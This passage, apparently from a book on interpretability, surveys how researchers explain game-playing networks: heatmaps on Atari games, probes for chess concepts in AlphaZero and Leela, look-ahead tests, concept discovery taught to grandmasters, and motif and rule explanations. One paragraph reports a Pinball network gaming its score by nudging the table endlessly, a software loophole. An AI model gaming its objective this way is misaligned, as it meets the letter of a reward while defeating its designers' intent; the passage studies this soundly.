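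The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position and has the network evaluate the positions it reaches. A move receives more visits if the network gave it a high probability or rated the positions after it highly. After a set number of these trials (800 during training), the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 60% and a sacrifice 10%. The early trials mostly follow the quiet move. But if the few that follow the sacrifice reach winning positions, the search visits the sacrifice more often, and it may end up with 600 of the 800 visits. Training then adjusts the network to give the sacrifice a probability of 600/800, or 75%, in that position. It also adjusts the value toward the final result of the game. The improved network guides the next searches. This cycle starts from random weights and continues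 for a million training steps.

It is easier to list the lines that a search visited than to find out why the network favoured them. In the version that McGrath and colleagues studied, twenty blocks of layers process the board in sequence, and each block produces 16,384 activations, 256 for every square.

### Heatmaps of video games

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse tag, to networks that play Atari games from pixels. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers divided the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average for the whole frame, and tracked this ratio over six training runs. The ball stood out first, then the paddle, and finally the corners of the playing field. By then the networks had learned to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall, an efficient strategy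 that human players also use.

In Pinball, a network scored better than humans, but after long training its heatmaps showed relevance on a few high-scoring switches and none on the flippers. The researchers looked at these games and saw the network nudge the table until the ball was near a switch. It sent the ball over the switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept nudging the ball back and forth to score without end, without needing the flippers. A real machine would register a tilt after a few strong nudges, but the game's software allowed them.

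The network had learned something about the software that was no use in real pinball. An update that limited nudging would make the strategy worthless. Both this strategy and the tunnel were visible on the screen, so the researchers could compare the heatmaps with what the networks did.

### Which chess pieces matter for a move

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) map which pieces matter to an engine's choice of move. This is more useful to a chess player than a map of pixels. They remove one piece at a time and have the engine rate the moves again. Their chess experiments used only the ratings from the engine, Stockfish, so the maps describe its output rather than anything inside it.

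In one position, Stockfish moves a white bishop to a square where it traps Black's queen and rook. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. Removing White's queen would make the bishop move much worse, but also every other move, so that queen doesn't explain the choice. Removing a certain black pawn would leave the bishop move as good as before but improve a different move. Earlier methods highlighted both White's queen and the pawn.

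To leave them out, Puri and colleagues first convert the ratings *Q* of all legal moves into shares. The share of the chosen move *m* is:

*P*(*m*) = exp *Q*(*m*) / Σₖ exp *Q*(*k*)

Let Δ*p* be the amount by which this share falls when a piece is removed. Removing the queen lowers all ratings roughly equally, so Δ*p* is close to zero. A second quantity, *D*, measures how much the shares of the other moves change relative to one another. Removing the pawn makes *D* large, so *K* = 1/(1 + *D*) is small. The score of a piece is 2*K*Δ*p*/(*K* + Δ*p*), which is low if either *K* or Δ*p* is low. With invented numbers, a knight with Δ*p* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.9 scores 0.72, while a pawn with Δ*p* = 0.3 and *K* = 0.2 scores 0.24.

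The researchers gave fifteen puzzles to forty players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000. Some puzzles came with a map and some without.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| Puri and colleagues' method | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Earlier method by Greydanus and others | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Earlier method by Iyer and others | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

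The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and others as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures. If the figures are right, a poor map is much worse than none. The good result also needs caution because the maps explained Stockfish's move, which gave players a hint about the solution. The study didn't test whether players who had seen maps were better at solving later puzzles without them, which would be evidence of learning.

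### Turning a story into a test

People easily make up stories about heatmaps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing networks from eleven papers that used heatmaps as evidence. All 46 assumed the network was focusing on a highlighted area, and 40 also explained the network's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that a network had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

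Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects the heatmap highlights, what the network has supposedly learned about them, and how it behaves as a result. An experimenter can then change the game and see whether the prediction holds. Atrey and colleagues did this with adjustable versions of two Atari games and three kinds of heatmap.

In Breakout, the heatmaps highlighted a tunnel in the bricks, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should be highlighted wherever it is. But the highlighting weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

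This result counts against the broader claim that this network had learned a general concept of a tunnel. It doesn't refute Lapuschkin and colleagues, who studied other networks with a different heatmap method and saw those networks dig tunnels. The test also examined the heatmap rather than the network's play. A network might use tunnels only where they usually appear, in which case both the highlighting and the skill would depend on location.

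Amidar, the other game, resembles Pac-Man. The heatmaps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Since the game runs the same way each time, a network could use the score to work out how far it has got and which action comes next. The researchers reset the displayed score, froze it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The network then earned fewer points, usually because its character died early, so it depended on the display. But the highlighting stayed much the same whether the change lowered performance a little or a lot, so the heatmaps had picked out a spurious correlation without showing how much it mattered.

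Atrey and colleagues also had the impression that Amidar's heatmaps highlighted enemies more when they were close to the player. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no relation between the two, and moving the enemies closer or further away made no clear difference.

### Probing for human chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations rather than its input. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts from an older version of Stockfish, which computes scores for features like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and wrote 116 more.

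For each concept, each block of layers and many stages of training, they trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. If *z*ₙ is the list of activations for position *n* and *c*ₙ is the value of the concept there, the probe predicts *w*·*z*ₙ + *b*. For concepts with a continuous score, training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise:

(1/*N*) Σₙ (*w*·*z*ₙ + *b* − *c*ₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| + λ|*b*|

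The first term is the average squared error. The penalties keep most weights at zero, so the probe can't build a complicated concept of its own from thousands of activations. The researchers scored the probes on new positions using *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

The input to a game-playing network already contains all the information about the position, so the network can only put that information into a form that a simple probe can read. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained probes on the raw input as well, for comparison. They also tried to predict random numbers with the probes, to check that the probes couldn't fit just anything.

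Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. After 64,000 training steps, a probe halfway through the network predicted Stockfish's overall score with an *r*² above 0.75. Many concepts began to get easier to predict at about 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, particularly ones about pawns, remained hard to predict throughout.

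The researchers tested how chess concepts related to AlphaZero's judgement by predicting its value output from a handful of them. The number and worth of the pieces began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between successive versions before seeing these results. He thought that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it judged the worth of pieces better, and that king safety made the main difference at 64,000. His agreement makes it less likely that the order is an artifact of the probing method.

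This order resembles the way people learn, but AlphaZero's openings did not follow human history. Its network initially gave all twenty first moves equal probability, then came to favor some of them, which reduced the entropy from 4.3 bits to about 3. Recorded human games before 1800 almost all opened with the same move, with an entropy of 0.33 bits, but first moves had become more varied by the end of the twentieth century, when the entropy was 1.87 bits.

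A probe for a concept can succeed even if the network doesn't use that concept, because the activations might represent something else that usually occurs with it. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation. It is also hard to change a position so that only one concept changes. If a queen shields its king from attack, removing the queen also puts the king in check. Researchers can change the activations instead, but this may produce a combination that never occurs in play and that later layers process incoherently.

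All of these concepts came from people, but *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a way to find concepts without human labels.

### Does a chess network look ahead?

One of McGrath and colleagues' probes predicted whether the opponent threatened checkmate, and it became more accurate in later layers. They inferred that the network looks at least one move ahead, before the tree search begins. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this idea by changing activations in Leela Chess Zero's network, which they used without its search.

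Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer that processes each of the 64 squares as a separate token, so researchers can examine the activations of one square at a time. The original network also receives earlier positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to use only the current position, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that this left its performance unchanged.

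The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If each player's turn counts as a move, the rook's move to h4 is the third. A network that looks ahead should have information about the third move when it chooses the first.

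The main test, activation patching, uses two almost identical positions. The researchers changed one detail of a puzzle in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered version. If this made the right move much less likely, that square held information the network needed.

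In layer 10, replacing the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the most important other square, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55. But h4 could matter for a simpler reason, such as being a good square for attacking the king.

Two more experiments make that less likely. The network is a transformer, so it moves information between squares through attention heads, which assign a weight to every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often moved information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When a rook made the third move, the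 researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information from that move's target square. They did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads of a different piece had little effect. So the network seems to compute what a piece would do after reaching its target square.

Finally, a probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

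These results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But the researchers had chosen difficult puzzles that Leela solved, many of them with sacrifices. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply went to a different square from the first move. The researchers examined only the best line, so they can't tell whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

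### A solution found and then dropped

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report thousands of puzzles in which the same network calculates the right line but plays the wrong move. They applied the network's final output stage to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped there. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 1,082 after layer 10 to 2,268 for the full network, but the full network failed some puzzles that an earlier layer had solved. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones, using selection rules similar to Jenner and colleagues'.

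Because the network has so many layers, an early one could pick the right move by luck. The team therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. These are averages, so some forgotten puzzles may still have been lucky guesses, but the network clearly used the look-ahead mechanism in many of them.

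In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Later layers generally favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. The researchers suspected that this preference for safe moves, usually sensible in chess, was overriding the calculated move. To test this, they shifted the activations late in the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

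On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the best shift and lost 129 that it had solved before. Shifts in random directions helped much less. But with the best shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so part of the gain must come from playing more aggressively in general, which tends to work in puzzles, and not from uncovering solutions already present. The experiment supports caution as one cause of the forgotten puzzles, but it doesn't establish how many of them caution explains.

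The training objective does not cause these failures. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play that move. The complete engine also recovers many of the solutions with enough search. A person would miss these solutions by studying only the network's preferred moves, but would predict the network's move incorrectly after finding the look-ahead mechanism.

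### Chess concepts when the starting position changes

A network may also fail because what it has learned applies only to familiar positions. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in random order, so memorised openings are useless, though the pieces move as usual. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960.

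They took positions illustrating six concepts from an existing test collection and had strong players label 240 new positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. One concept is the knight outpost, a well-protected square deep in enemy territory where a knight can sit. They then trained three types of probe. The table gives the accuracy of concept vectors, the most accurate type.

| Concept | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
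|---|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advance | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Kingside pawn advance | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. They report a drop of 10–20% in their abstract, but across all three types of probe the drop from the first column to the second ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Most of the accuracy carries over to Chess960. The figures in the last column may be low simply because those probes were trained on only 240 positions.

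The drop could also come from the probes, which can learn spurious correlations of their own. If most of the outpost examples in ordinary chess come from a few openings, a probe can learn to partly detect those openings instead of outposts. It could then do worse on Chess960 even if the network represents outposts equally well in both games.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. The paper describes this as a drift toward "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues saw similar declines in AlphaZero for threats and differences in pieces, but offered the less dramatic explanation that later layers may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. A concept that a probe doesn't find in a late layer could still have helped determine the move.

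Two controls from the earlier studies would help explain why probe accuracy drops on Chess960. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on the raw input, and Jenner and colleagues trained them on a network with random weights. If probes like these lost as much accuracy on Chess960, the drop would come from the positions used to train the probes and would be little evidence of what the chess network has learned.

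## Can new concepts be extracted from a game-playing network and taught to experts?

A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for chess concepts without naming any in advance, then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, describes the procedure in more detail.

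### What only the machine knows

Schut and colleagues use H for everything people know and M for everything a machine knows. The overlap, M∩H, contains ideas that both have, such as the value of a queen. Most earlier research on chess networks studied this overlap. The rest of M, written M−H, is machine-unique knowledge, and their best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37.

A program can be stronger than people because it calculates more, because it combines known ideas in new ways, or because it uses ideas that people lack. Schut and colleagues leave out calculation and count the other two as machine-unique, so a known idea used in an unfamiliar kind of position qualifies. The definition is generous, but a player who learned to use a known idea in more positions would still have learned something.

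Nobody can list everything in H or M, so the researchers used games as substitutes. They looked for ideas that appear in AlphaZero's games but not in grandmasters' games. The substitution is imperfect, since a grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because the consequences are too hard to calculate at the board.

### From rejected moves to a concept vector

The search began with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself. The researchers kept 3,974 positions in which the final program preferred a different move from an earlier version rated 75 Elo points lower. The earlier version was already very strong, so the difference came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

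In each position, AlphaZero's tree search chooses one line of moves and rejects many others. Schut and colleagues assumed that it chooses a line because that line contains more of some concept, such as active pieces, than the rejected ones. They compared the chosen line only with lines that the search had rated clearly worse or visited clearly less often, since a choice between nearly equal lines might be arbitrary.

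Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the network's activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ,ⱼ⁻ its activations at the same point in a rejected line that branches off at move *j*. The concept vector *v* is the solution to this problem:

minimise Σᵢ |*v*ᵢ|

subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ,ⱼ⁻ for every *t* and *j*

The conditions require the vector *v* to score the chosen line at least as high as each rejected line at every step. As in the probes for human concepts, minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v* keeps most of them at zero. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

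A vector of zeros satisfies all these conditions as written, so a working version has to require some minimum difference. Suppose the minimum is 1 and each position has only three activations. The chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by 2, 1 and −1 after one move, and by 4, −1 and 3 after two. Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times, and the solution is *v* = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives differences of 1 and 2.

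A real layer can have 16,384 activations, but one starting position gives only a few dozen conditions. Many vectors can satisfy these by chance, so the researchers looked for other positions in which the same vector also scored AlphaZero's chosen line higher at every step. They called these positions prototypes and used them as examples of the concept.

The researchers tested the approach on concepts that people had already labelled. For each concept, they used some of the positions to find a vector, then checked how often its conditions held in the rest. In the last layer before the network divides into its move and value outputs, the conditions held 99% of the time for the presence of a type of piece, 92% for themes from a collection of strategic puzzles and 76% for concepts from Stockfish. Shifting the network's activations along the vector for a strategic theme also helped it solve puzzles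 on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these vectors. Because these tests used known concepts, they support the method but don't show that any particular new vector stands for a single idea.

### Can a weaker network learn it?

Schut and colleagues tested which vectors were useful by teaching each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose as the student the latest version that picked the same move as the final program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

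For the concepts shown in the paper, about 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. The student hadn't seen the test positions, so it can't have memorised the answers.

Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the final program's move probabilities as the answers. They improved less on the concept's prototypes than the student trained on prototypes, as expected if the prototypes taught that concept. But they also improved less on random positions. The prototypes were therefore better training material in general, so the concept may account for only part of the student's progress.

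### Is it missing from human games?

A second filter removed concepts that human games represent as well as AlphaZero's do. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. From each set of activations they calculated a list of basic directions, *u*ᵢʰ for the human games and *u*ᵢᵃ for AlphaZero's. The novelty score compares how well *k* directions from each list can rebuild the concept vector:

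novelty = min ‖*v* − Σ βᵢ*u*ᵢʰ‖² − min ‖*v* − Σ γᵢ*u*ᵢᵃ‖²

The sums run over *k* directions, and each minimum uses the best possible weights βᵢ or γᵢ. Suppose *v* is (3, 4), the direction from human games is (1, 0), and the direction from AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The human direction can rebuild only the 3, which leaves an error of 4² = 16. AlphaZero's direction can rebuild only the 4, which leaves an error of 3² = 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7. The researchers kept a concept if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both filters.

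This filter is biased towards AlphaZero because the vectors came from AlphaZero's own games. Directions from those games may fit the vectors better even when people already know the idea. Running known human concepts through the same filter would show how many it wrongly accepts as new.

The broader evidence for machine-unique knowledge comes from comparing ranks. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions in it. For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) have rank 1 because they point in the same direction, and adding (0, 1) raises the rank to 2. The researchers treat rank as a rough measure of how many concepts the games contain.

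| Part of the network | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Last shared layer (19) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Value output, first layer (20) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Value output, second layer (21) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Move output, first layer (23) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The rank in layer 19 is about 5% higher for AlphaZero's games than for human games, and in layer 23 it is 3% higher, so the search for new concepts concentrated on those layers. Schut and colleagues argue that a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the difference, because the input rank was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. But the input rank is a crude measure of variety. Two collections of positions can have the same pieces on the same squares in very different combinations, and later layers respond to combinations. The higher rank shows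 that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games don't, but this could be unusual positions or unknown ideas.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the puzzles comes from the opening, just before White's ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the same bishop two squares further along the diagonal, to g5. If Black attacks it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

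That pawn decides the outcome of one later line, in which White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White has the better position, but White is losing if the pawn is still on h7.

After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and pointed out that White could later attack the pawn on h6 with its own pawns. Chess players already knew that a bishop can provoke such a weakness. Schut and colleagues think the new idea may be to use that weakness to prepare a queen sacrifice whose benefits come much later.

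In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. The researchers describe the concept as improving one's pieces and restricting the opponent's while exploiting tactical weaknesses. They admit that what the puzzles have in common may not be clear, and their description is broad enough to fit a lot of good chess.

To clarify what the concepts mean, the researchers built a graph linking concepts that tend to occur in the same positions. The graph linked the concept with the bishop move to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the whole graph contained 29% of all possible links, more than 200 per concept, so a single link narrows a concept's meaning only a little.

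### Four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They worked at home and had about five hours for the study, in three phases:

- In the first phase, they had two hours to choose a move in each of four puzzles per concept and write down their thoughts. Three of the players received three concepts and one received four.
- In the second phase, they had an hour to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line and some alternatives.
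- In the third phase, they had two hours to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments gave the wrong reason for it.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
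|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The published article gives the count as 7 of 15 but still reports the improvement that matches 7 of 16.

All four players improved. On the concept with the bishop move, one player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. On another concept, which involved valuing space above material, a player found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one because it left Black a pawn ahead. The researchers concluded that this player had probably not learned the concept.

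### How much can 103 answers show?

The article doesn't give the following figures, but they can be calculated from its published counts. If every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall improvement of 22 percentage points would run from about 4 to 40 points. The first player contributes almost half of the extra correct answers. Without that player, the improvement is 16 points and the interval runs from about −5 to 38, so the improvement could be due to chance. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four improving.

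Schut and colleagues also compare results by concept. Performance rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The changes are whole numbers that add up to eleven extra puzzles, so with eight rises and two falls the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant with the larger figure, but it would be much less certain than the article implies. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

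Neither the article nor the preprint's account of the protocol describes a control group. Players might do better on a second set of puzzles because they have warmed up or because the puzzles are easier. Random assignment makes the two sets equally hard on average, but each set has only four puzzles per concept, so one easy puzzle can raise the score for a concept by 25 percentage points.

Seeing twelve surprising solutions might teach a player to pass over the natural move on the next set and look for a strange one, without teaching any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players already search for non-obvious moves. At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style well because he had worked on the earlier study of its chess knowledge.

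When the researchers trained the student networks, they controlled for general learning by giving some networks random positions. A study with people could use a similar control, with one group of players studying AlphaZero's lines for the tested concept and another studying equally surprising lines for other concepts. If surprising lines alone raised scores to 35% and lines for the right concept raised them to 47%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 260 answers per group, or more than twenty players with twelve puzzles each. Few grandmasters play at this level, but the article's supplement includes the puzzles, so other researchers could test somewhat weaker players.

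### Is AlphaZero's move the right answer?

The scoring measures agreement with AlphaZero, and agreeing with AlphaZero isn't always the same as playing good chess. In one drawn position, AlphaZero advances a pawn and forces an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw but gave a human opponent chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero evaluates moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so it doesn't favor moves that make the draw harder for the opponent.

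In another puzzle, several moves were about equally good, and the researchers acknowledge that the example taught little. They chose not to require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the alternatives, because that would have favoured forcing tactics over quiet strategy, so a player could lose a point for an equally good move. Rating every answer with a strong engine would show whether the players' moves became better or only more like AlphaZero's.

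A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, questions whether the players lacked the concepts. Its author argues that people often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a move in their calculations. The bishop puzzle supports this view, since players know how to provoke a pawn and the hard part is seeing several moves ahead that the queen sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6. The researchers also noticed that in the third phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

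Studying AlphaZero's lines for an hour can't have made the grandmasters much better at calculating. If their improvement was real, they must have learned something else, perhaps which unlikely moves to examine more closely. That would be useful to a player and fit the researchers' broad definition of machine-unique knowledge, but it wouldn't show that each vector corresponds to a separate concept that a player can learn.

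### Putting an engine's reasons into words

The grandmasters had to work out each idea from examples, because the method does not describe the ideas. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) try to explain in words why an engine prefers one move to another. Each explanation uses motifs, which are properties that a position either has or lacks, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". A language model writes each motif as a short program, so a computer can check whether any position has it.

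A motif can fit the examples for an irrelevant reason. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" was true of the positions that followed the better move and false of those that followed the worse one, but it said little about why White stood better. It resembles the watermark on the otter pictures. To catch such motifs, Press and Golubev test them on three kinds of position that the language model hasn't seen:

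- positions that follow the engine's best move and keep its advantage
- positions that follow a weaker first move
- "nearby negatives", which begin with the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake

The pawn was still on d6 in a nearby negative, which showed that the motif was a poor explanation. Each motif is tested on eight positions of each of the three kinds, and its generalisation score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three kinds.

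When Press and Golubev simply asked eight language models for motifs, the average scores on 100 chess positions ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. Their own method, BinProp, has a language model propose general motifs one at a time and checks each on 200,000 positions, half of them good for the player to move and half bad. It measures:

Δ = share of good positions with the motif − share of bad positions with it

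The player is ahead in material in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, so the difference, Δ, is 56 percentage points for this motif. BinProp keeps a motif if its Δ is above one point and it doesn't overlap too much with a better one. To explain a move, BinProp picks motifs that have a high Δ and separate the positions after that move from those after the alternative. Average scores rose to between 17.4% and 29.6%. Anthropic's Fable 5 gained the most, rising from 3.1% to 29.6%. In Go, the four best models' scores rose from 15.9–24.5% to 30.0–31.4%.

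Under the scoring rule, a program that answered "true" or "false" by tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%, so these scores are less impressive than they may seem. Real motifs can do worse because they often give the same answer for similar positions, and so fail on all the nearby negatives. Part of BinProp's advantage could therefore come from motifs that change their answer more often, whether or not they describe better chess. When Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best motif from all eight models for each position, the average reached 66%, but picking the best of 24 coin-tossing programs in the same way would give about 60%.

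Other evidence suggests that the score does measure something about chess. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs and had them compare the engine's best line with a weaker one. Evaluators built from sets with higher generalisation scores agreed with the engine more often (correlation 0.66). One individual motif also did very well, scoring 87.5%, although it came from direct prompting and not from BinProp. It required an advanced white bishop to attack a square next to Black's king.

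Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes an even split. Two players judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. The players only chose which explanation they found better and didn't have to use it to solve a new position.

Most of the motifs are also familiar. Material advantage and having both bishops appear in the majority of the sets, which is unsurprising because language models learn about chess from human writing. A few are odd, such as a rule that compares how many of each side's legal moves would risk losing the piece that moves. Even if such a rule were new and useful, it might not be part of the engine's reasoning. BinProp uses the engine's moves and ratings but not its activations, and it does not claim to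 reproduce how the engine decides.

Press and Golubev cite a study by Cui and others (2026) that comes closer to testing whether people can use such explanations. It turned engine lines into written plans and tested whether people and language models could follow them when the opponent's replies differed from those in the line. Memorising the line isn't enough to pass, so this tests understanding better than asking which of two texts someone prefers.

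### Strategies as short rules

A rule that also gives the player a move would be easier to apply than a property of a position. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) wrote chess tactics as rules in formal logic. Their rule for a fork, for example, suggests moving a piece to a square where it attacks the opponent's king and another piece at once. They adapted seven such rules from a 1992 program that had learned them from examples a person had labelled.

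They tested the rules on 325,830 positions from online games. Coverage is the share of positions in which a rule applies, and it was 32% for the fork. Divergence measures how much worse the rule's suggestions are than an engine's best moves, according to that engine. If a rule suggests up to three moves and *e*ᵢ is the error of the *i*th, its divergence is the average over positions of:

Σᵢ *e*ᵢ / log₂(1 + *i*)

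When Stockfish rated the moves, all seven rules had a higher divergence than random legal moves. The fork rule had a divergence of 676, compared with 328 for random moves. One likely reason is that the rule, as the paper describes it, doesn't account for whether the opponent can capture the forking piece. When the researchers used Maia, an engine trained to play like a human beginner, five of the seven rules came closer to its choices than random moves did. They concluded that the rules resemble a beginner's play.

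The comparison with random moves may be unfair to the rules. The formula adds up the errors of all the suggested moves, so three equally bad moves count 2.13 times as much as one. The random baseline seems to have suggested only one move per position. If so, some of the rules might have beaten it on Stockfish's ratings if they had also suggested only one.

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learned rules for tactics directly from games, so nobody had to label examples of each tactic. The system searched for rules that would reproduce moves from 1,297 positions in beginners' games. On 100 new positions, the rules imitated beginners better than random moves did. The paper cites nothing later than 2023, so the work may be older than its date.

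A grandmaster would learn nothing from rules that imitate beginners. The same method could in principle learn rules from a strong engine's moves, but those rules would have to describe much subtler choices. AlphaZero's bishop move works because of a queen sacrifice several moves later, and a rule that recognised all such positions might be too long for a person to use.

Krishnan and colleagues also trained a network to write short programs for a simulated robot that moves around a grid. The programs contain readable instructions such as "turn left" and "while the front is clear". The network matched or beat an earlier method on five of six tasks and examined far fewer candidate programs. They leave it to future work to test whether people understand the strategies and play better after learning them.

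Krishnan and Martens proposed a test without people, in which Maia would play against a copy of itself that follows the rules whenever they apply. If the copy won more games, following the rules would lead to good moves for a player of Maia's strength. But the copy would apply every rule perfectly, while a person has to remember the rule and notice during a game that it applies.

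## Have scientists learned something new by explaining a model?

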